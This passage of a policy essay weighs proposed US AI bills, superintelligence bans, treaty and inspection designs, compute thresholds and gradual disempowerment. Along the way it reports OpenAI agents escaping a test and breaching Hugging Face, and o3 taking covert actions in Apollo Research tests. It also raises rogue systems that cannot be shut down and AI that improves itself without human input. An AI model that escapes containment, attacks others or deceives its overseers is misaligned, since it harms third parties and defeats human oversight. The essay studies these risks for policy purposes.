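| American AI Security Act | The NSA, whose recommendations a developer would generally have to carry out | Before release, in a review of 30 days that the government could extend by another 30 |

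The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), is the broadest of these. It would apply to a model that a company was still training or using only in-house, where European law is weakest. But the secretary would have to recognise the danger while it was still imminent. OpenAI recognised the July attack only after it had ended, and a government department would usually know less than the developer.

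The secretary might also hesitate to call a risk "catastrophic". Under the June draft that the bill grew from, a risk was catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property damage above $1 billion. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of both thresholds. An official could have argued that agents capable of the breach might do far worse, but the company would have had a reasonable case for continuing.

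Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, yet the bill would not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and OpenAI had not released the model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a new model, however capable, because it would have no revenue from the previous year.

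Its penalties are stronger. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. After 30 days, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would owe up to $600 million, which equals the largest European fine it could face, and the penalty would keep growing. But the company would still take in about $55 million a day in revenue, so a reckless one could afford to refuse for some time.

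The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence, but developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The NSA would examine abilities that could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it might not examine a model's tendency to resist its developers. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed going further by requiring every AI company to hold a public charter. Her proposal is only a framework so far, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it does not define "AI company". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further than both proposals.

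These bills mainly address sudden catastrophes. The proposals for gradual disempowerment are milder. Senator Mark Warner, for example, has proposed a fund to retrain workers and help employers keep them, and he and Senator Mike Rounds want a commission on how the job market is changing. Such measures could make losing a job much less painful, but they would not limit how much work or how many decisions people hand to AI.

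### The votes needed to overcome a veto

None of these bills has become law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December, but he told an audience in California that "it is a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

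The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, that figure may include voters who were angry about electricity prices but had no view on loss of control.

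House members set out several plans in November. Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Her new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits for AI that helps build its successors. By 19 November she had released a summary but no text. More than two dozen members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures as they happen.

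A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. That looks achievable, since Wiblin counts Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the Republican senators already pressing for action. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to defy a president of their own party who opposes binding rules.

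Wiblin thinks Congress could win such majorities now for modest measures, perhaps including incident reports and kill switches, but not for rules strong enough to slow the race. Members could also attach provisions to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto, or make company staff answer questions under oath. Hearings need no presidential signature, and the public might learn more from them about the July breach than OpenAI has disclosed.

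He expects that anything stronger would require another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach. He may be right about the politics, and he sensibly wants people to draft good laws before it happens. But his list of possible events includes a second break-in, a pandemic caused by AI, and a rogue system that nobody can fully shut down. A law passed after such a system had escaped control could not undo the event.

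## Proposed bans on superintelligence and international agreements

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would intervene earlier by making it illegal to build such a system. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea to debates early this century, when thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving AI could outpace human oversight. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

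Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the Sanders and Casar bill would let officials shut down a dangerous system. It would also require companies to get government permission before developing or releasing an advanced model.

### What the bill would ban

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

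The sponsors had narrowed this wording since early September. Their first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered any system that could "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale the day the sponsors announced the bill. Greg Brockman said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. The bill might therefore have outlawed Astra under the first definition.

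The newer definition is looser, but a court would still have to decide which humans and domains to use for the comparison. A model might beat the average person at most written work but lose to a specialist in each field. The other half of the definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government.

Perhaps for this reason, the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI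 Superintelligence*).

Testers can look for these abilities today, so this may be the most practical part of the bill, but it also covers much more than the title suggests. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of Apollo Research's tests in 2025, before the training meant to stop such actions. Officials who took "deceive humans" literally might have to ban most of the chatbots now on sale. Otherwise, they would have to decide how much deception is too much, and would face the ambiguity that Anthropic found in its own thresholds.

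### The pause, the department and the penalties

The temporary part of the bill is a pause on advanced AI. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. No company could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one it had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Read literally, the pause could also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, so the final text would need an exception.

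The pause has no fixed end. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 mostly by combining 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have far fewer people to draw on, and it would compete with AI companies for the same small group of experts. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules.

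After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including the pre-release research and testing that Europe exempts. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people would still have enough control over the system to destroy it.

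The penalties are far heavier than any discussed so far. People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a firm to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

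Suppose a company worth $500 billion could make an extra $1 billion by breaking a rule. A 0.2 per cent chance of dissolution would cancel the gain (0.002 × $500 billion = $1 billion). A certain fine of $0.6 billion, the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue, would still leave it $0.4 billion ahead. The threat of dissolution should deter a firm that wants to stay in business. It would do less to deter people who thought that a superintelligence would be worth more than the company, or that it would put them beyond the reach of any court.

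Both versions were still in committee in November. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, but reported that several employees of AI companies support it. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

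Since the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, has asked Democrats to make a pause and a ban their priority from the first day of the new Congress. It isn't clear that voters gave Democrats a mandate for this. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on about 45 data centre measures in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones, but that voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Brendan Steinhauser, an ally who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

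### How a compute threshold loses its force

The bill's threshold of 10^25 operations is the same as the European Union's and has the same weakness. It is based on the computation used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022. This is twice the bill's threshold of 10^25. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the computation needed to match GPT-4 would fall to the threshold in about eight months, and below it after that.

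The table shows what happens to a model that takes exactly 10^25 operations at the start. Each chip is assumed to perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 1,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 289 days | $14 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 96 days | $4.6 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 32 days | $1.5 million |
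| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 11 days | $0.5 million |

After three years, a model that had once required the department's permission would cost about as much as a house in an expensive city and would be at one twenty-seventh of the threshold. The estimate of a threefold yearly gain is uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, so the three-year gain could be between about sixfold and nearly 150-fold. Chips are also getting cheaper, which would lower the cost further.

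The bill would address this by having the head of the department adjust the threshold every year, which is much better than a fixed number. A separate Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and allows another definition only if Congress approves a rule from the energy secretary, according to a summary by Congress Docket. With a threefold annual gain, a delay of about two years in Congress would weaken the threshold as much as raising it from 10^25 to 10^26.

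But an annual adjustment works only if it lowers the threshold far enough. To keep covering the same abilities, the secretary would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. Each cut would cover more organisations, including universities and small firms, all with a reason to object. The frontier companies would ask for a higher threshold, arguing that models at the old level had turned out to be harmless. They might often be right about those models, which would make it harder to resist their arguments about the next ones.

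Even a perfectly adjusted threshold for training operations would miss some ways to make AI more capable. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's skill for a fraction of the computation. It can also let a finished model reason for longer before answering, or run thousands of copies together, as OpenAI's agents did by accident in July. These methods add little to the count of training operations. The ban on precursor characteristics would apply regardless of the count, so it could catch some of these cases, but only if somebody tested the models.

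A compute threshold is still useful for deciding whom to inspect. Large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, which officials can count. A company also knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for ability. But a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

### What a national ban cannot reach

Under the bill, a company in Shenzhen could legally continue work that a company in San Francisco had to stop. American law could punish American citizens and firms, and the bill would use export controls to keep chips from foreign projects, but American officials could not shut down a data centre in China. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry, among others, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

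A ban in the United States alone would slow the field for a time. Most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the country, so the ban would stop most of the biggest projects. It would also prevent new American advances from reaching rivals through published research, hired staff or stolen weights. But if the leading foreign developer were a year behind, it could reach today's American frontier in about a year, and the ban would then have no effect on whether anyone went further. American researchers might also move abroad.

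*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements. Congress can make seeking such agreements national policy, but the president conducts the negotiations. President Trump, using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He also said that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. If a later president signed a treaty, it would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

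### What international bodies can require today

The United Nations has two standing arrangements for AI. The scientific panel whose warnings opened this discussion assesses evidence, and the General Assembly instructed it not to prescribe policy. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the same time, where governments and other groups exchange experience. Its meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither arrangement can make a country disclose a training run, admit an inspector or stop any AI project. They are useful because they give governments a common account of the facts, without which a treaty would be hard to negotiate.

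Agreement between the United States and China matters most. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American government announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, for instance, a quick explanation that no government had ordered the attack might prevent retaliation.

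However, a government can share only what it knows. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, and any message to Beijing about a similar attack on a Chinese company would have been delayed at least as long. Dialogue also doesn't allow either side to verify what the other says. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would go much further than dialogue.

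A declaration on AI by 22 countries, also from September, has a similar limit. Unlike a treaty, a declaration normally creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. It may still help to build a coalition, but countries without large AI clusters can't stop superintelligence by agreeing among themselves unless they supply something its builders need.

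A few countries control the supply of advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. If the governments of these countries acted together, they could restrict the supply of new chips without the consent of every country that wanted them. This is the main reason some researchers think a treaty on AI could be enforceable.

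### A treaty with limits and inspectors

One of the most complete designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the institute's Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI until the work could continue safely. People could still use existing models.

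The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold and a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to declare it and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI processors, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. The coalition would also watch chip factories so that new chips went only to such facilities. Inspectors would verify how the owners used the chips.

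The figure of 16 makes sense given the training limit. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, and a smaller group would take longer. A hundred groups of 16 working together over the internet could in principle reach it in about 18 days, although slow connections would delay them. The coalition would therefore need to know who had bought the chips as well as where the big clusters were.

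Scher and colleagues address the erosion of the threshold more directly than Sanders and Casar do. Besides letting officials change the numbers, they would prohibit research that makes training more efficient or otherwise brings superintelligence closer. If nobody found better methods, training with 10^24 operations would keep producing systems of about the same ability. The research ban is a logical response to the problem, but it is also the most troubling part of the design. Because an idea for a better training method can fit in an email or in someone's head, governments would have to monitor what some scientists worked on and question them about it, and many ordinary advances in computing could come under suspicion.

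Countries that broke the agreement would face increasing pressure, starting with measures such as sanctions. If credible evidence showed that someone was about to create a superintelligence, members could resort to sabotage or, ultimately, force, even against a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that new methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist.

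Even under this agreement, gradual disempowerment could continue. Companies could keep replacing staff with the models they already had, and would probably get better at it with practice. The treaty would limit how capable the replacements became, which might leave people with more of the work that machines do badly. The American bill is similar, although a determined official might argue that its ban on systems able to "disempower humanity" covers gradual disempowerment.

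### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

Nuclear arms control shows that distrustful rivals can still accept inspection. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each deploy no more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads, as counted by the treaty's rules. Each could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. They also exchanged data about their missiles and bombers and gave each an identifying number, so an inspector could compare what was in a silo with what the owner had declared.

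Large training runs are in some ways easier to find than warheads. A warhead fits in a lorry, but 100,000 AI chips need roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, along with buildings and cooling equipment that satellites can see. The chip supply also depends on a handful of companies, much as a bomb depends on enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make.

A ban on superintelligence would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, because finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is computing. A silo has one purpose, but a data centre can train a forbidden model one day and serve harmless customers the next, using the same chips and a similar amount of power. Inspectors would have to check the computation itself, and the owner would have good reasons to resist, since the records could expose trade secrets or military work. Engineers have proposed ways for a chip to report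 what kind of work it has done without revealing the details, but nobody has shown that such a system could withstand a determined state's efforts to defeat it.

Nuclear inspectors also have physical advantages that AI inspectors lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year, but the plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall in the same way. Stolen plutonium is also missing from where it was stored, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

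The biggest difference between nuclear arms control and a ban on superintelligence is how much cheating each can tolerate. If Russia had hidden ten extra warheads, the balance with the United States would hardly have changed. If a superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, one successful violation would be too many. Suppose the world has ten million advanced chips and inspectors account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 could together perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^25 in about three days.

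Scher and colleagues set their ceiling very low so that a project could break it and still be far from superintelligence. A smaller secret project of 1,000 chips would pass the ceiling within a month, though it would need nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations. That would give inspectors time to find it, but only if the ban on efficiency research also held.

Nuclear treaties have an encouraging record but provide no guarantee, because states can evade or leave them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and treaties probably helped limit the number, along with alliances and the cost of building a bomb. But Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced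 its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Many people inside the AI companies want something less drastic than a ban. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want the world to be able to slow down if it chooses to, but they don't ask for an immediate halt.

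In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic acted on the first proposal by itself but could not do so on the other two. Lawsuits over alleged coordination show that even talks between companies carry some legal risk.

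Unlike a ban, a slowdown would not require anyone to define superintelligence, which is a practical advantage. Governments could respond to several rough measures of progress and ease or tighten the pace as they learned more. A slowdown would also restrict companies less, because they could keep selling better products. Suppose the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months. In two years it would grow 64-fold. If governments lengthened the doubling time to eight months, it would grow eightfold in two years and take four years to grow 64-fold.

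People would therefore gain two years before agents could complete tasks 64 times as long as they can now. Researchers could use the time to improve safety cases, and legislatures could pass some of the pending bills. But agents would still reach that level, so a slowdown prevents loss of control only if people solve the problem in the extra time or stop if they can't. Without an agreed point at which everyone must stop, the same companies could make the same argument about their rivals later, when their models are more capable.

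Pacing also needs many of the same verification tools as a ban, because a country that promises to slow down can cheat, and its rivals will want to inspect its chips. *Pacing the Frontier* sensibly asks for the tools first, since they would be useful whichever policy governments chose. Members of Congress from both parties have responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct federal officials to track how far AI is automating its own development. The act would give the government better information but no power to act on it.

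Sanders is impatient with this approach, with some reason. According to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked for a six-month pause in 2023. It also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined, and that Amodei took a similar position in February. In early September, Sanders's office complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to act on such statements. Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly addresses that complaint. But if leaders all say they would stop if the others did, a government could solve that problem for them, at least within its own borders.

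### Secret projects, concentrated power and lost benefits

Critics of a ban often say that law-abiding companies would stop while the most reckless groups or governments carried on in secret. Judging by the numbers above, this objection seems weaker for now than it sounds. A project on the scale of today's frontier needs huge amounts of power and hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might talk. Secrecy would also slow it down. The objection becomes stronger each year that methods improve, because a hidden project can be smaller. A ban would probably delay superintelligence, perhaps for a long time, but supporters can't promise that it would last for ever.

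A harder objection concerns the power enforcement would give governments. An official who can approve or forbid every advanced model could favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. A government might also forbid private projects while continuing its own military project, which would leave a single state in control of the most powerful AI in existence. Under the treaty design, the United States and China would dominate a body that could threaten other countries with force. An attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

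Supporters can reply that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies with unelected leaders. A department answers to Congress and the courts, and a treaty could require inspections of government laboratories too. These are good replies for the American bill but less convincing for the treaty, because no court could restrain two superpowers that agreed to misuse it. The treaty's defenders would have to argue that superintelligence is more dangerous than the treaty's enforcers, which is a judgment about politics as much as about AI.

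The last common objection is that a ban would lead to more deaths. Casar says that his bill would not pause all AI, and that he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI may bring. But a more capable system might bring them sooner. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, or 0.075 per cent of the about eight billion people alive. Counting only the deaths of people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

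Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent will think that a year of careful work could easily reduce it enough to justify the delay, because removing a hundredth of the risk would be more than enough. But someone who puts it at one in a million will see the delay as a terrible waste, and will be right if the estimate is right. The calculation also assumes that the delay ends. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence that governments could lift once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, so a future Congress would have to repeal it before anyone could build even a system that scientists agreed was safe.

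## Gradual displacement and rules that keep a human in charge

A permanent ban on superintelligence would still let employers and governments hand more and more work to AI systems that fall short of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over its own future through ordinary progress of this kind, even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

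### Why institutions have needed people

People influence companies and governments on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a product or choose one job over another. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence, though less visibly, because these institutions need them. Companies need workers to make things and customers with wages to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even ideas need living people to repeat them, so a creed that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. These institutions have often been cruel, but to function they have had to keep enough people healthy, skilled and cooperative.

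In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including whatever they move into next.

Suppose the government in the earlier example, which depends on wage taxes, runs a country with a national income of $100 billion, of which workers earn $60 billion and the owners of capital $40 billion. It taxes both at 30 per cent, so it collects $30 billion, $18 billion of it from wages. AI then triples the national income to $300 billion, but total wages fall to $15 billion. At the same tax rates, the government now collects $90 billion, only $4.5 billion of it from wages.

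Suppose a schools programme costs $1.5 billion a year and raises wages by 10 per cent. In the old economy it brought in $1.8 billion in extra tax, so even a government that cared only about revenue would have funded it. It brings in only $0.45 billion in the new economy. The government is three times richer and could easily afford the schools, but it no longer has a financial reason to run them. A general strike, which would once have stopped most of the economy, would now threaten perhaps 5 per cent of the government's revenue.

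Citizens still have their votes, and a government that wants to win the next election may well keep the schools open. But citizens would no longer have the leverage that came from paying taxes and being able to strike. The government might also need fewer people to carry out its orders. Rulers have always had to allow for the possibility that police officers and soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, and an automated force would remove this check.

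Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and needs its citizens' taxes less. These states can often ignore their citizens. The outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so its example is more encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions.

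### How one loss leads to another

Nobody in the invented country has to want this result. A company that makes people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI act alone, and it may lose its customers. Governments face similar pressure from other governments, especially in defence. Students avoid training for work they expect AI to take over, and firms stop paying for that training. A few years later the country lacks skilled people, and AI has become harder to do without.

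Voters could ask the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, and it may be the best policy available. But citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would protect themselves economically by relying more on a government they had less influence over. Capital owners would pay 95 per cent of the taxes in the example. They could use that position to lobby for lighter rules, and use their AI systems to persuade the public that the rules were unnecessary.

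Culture might not correct the problem either, if AI writes much of what people read and serves many of them as a friend or adviser. A small example of a cultural pattern spreading through machines began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed an erratic personality called Sydney and users posted their conversations with it online. Those conversations entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models imitated Sydney after only a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but Sydney's survival no longer depended much on whether it was useful to people.

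In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many of them can't afford necessities. The loss of influence is easier to believe than the destitution, which depends a good deal on whether governments would let their own populations go hungry in a booming economy. The paper explains how each pressure could work but doesn't measure its strength.

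### Why obedient AI would not prevent it

No AI system in the invented country disobeyed anyone. Each company's AI cut costs because its owner asked it to, and the finance ministry's AI reported accurately that the schools lost money. An honest AI could warn its owner that everyone was losing influence, but an owner who responded by rehiring people would lose business to competitors who ignored the same warning. The owners face the same dilemma as the two companies deciding whether to pause, except that there are many more of them and there is no single moment of decision.

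*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes a serious objection to this. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all the income will go to people. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax more than half of it. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers and be few enough to make a deal, so it is hard to see how competition would strip them of power too. The essay concludes that the real dangers are misaligned AI and the concentration of power in a small group of people. Its guess is that all humans losing power even though AI is fully aligned is about ten times less likely than either.

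This objection is persuasive about the leaders and owners. But in the invented country, $285 billion of the $300 billion goes to whoever owns the capital, and most people might own very little. If a few thousand people commanded everything, nearly everyone would still be sidelined, so the objection gives most people little reassurance.

The essay also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be right for many decisions. Someone who hires a good accountant hands over work but keeps her power as long as she can dismiss him. The danger is in handing over decisions that nobody can later reclaim. The essay is also optimistic because a gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond. But in the tax example, citizens become less able to force a response as the problem grows, so delay does harm even when nothing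 dramatic happens.

Others question the assumptions behind this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, by a self-described newcomer to the field, doubts that institutions serve people well even now. It cites a study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites. If that is right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and less power to defend it.

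### The duty to put a person in the decision

The closest thing to a legal safeguard against gradual displacement is a rule that a human must take part in certain decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including this one, will not begin to apply until December 2027.

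When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But European or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily determine whether oversight is effective in the sense that Article 14 requires. Checking whether a tired official would press a stop button is much harder than checking that the button exists. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law concentrates on the developer and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a caseworker with 200 files to clear by five o'clock will probably trust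 the software, whatever warning it displays.

California's version, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", is more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its author said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", according to Sen. McNerney's office. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data used. In a legal dispute, once it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied.

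However, the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. Suppose software marks a warehouse worker for dismissal because her scanner recorded few parcels. Her manager can check the scanner records, see the same low numbers and approve the dismissal, even if the scanner was faulty. An employer that breaks the rule faces a penalty of $500 per violation, although a court can add punitive damages and legal fees. If the employer expected to be caught one time in ten, the basic penalty would average $50 per violation, less than the cost of an hour of many managers' time.

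The law is also narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). A related law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

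These rules give individuals useful protection from a machine's mistakes, but they have little bearing on whether the machine takes over the work. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* notes that the state's new laws are mostly not about using AI to replace workers. A company could close a department and give its work to AI, as long as people made that decision. Article 14 has a similar gap. A benefits office may have a working stop button, but if it has dismissed the staff who used to assess claims, stopping the AI would also stop the payments.

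### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

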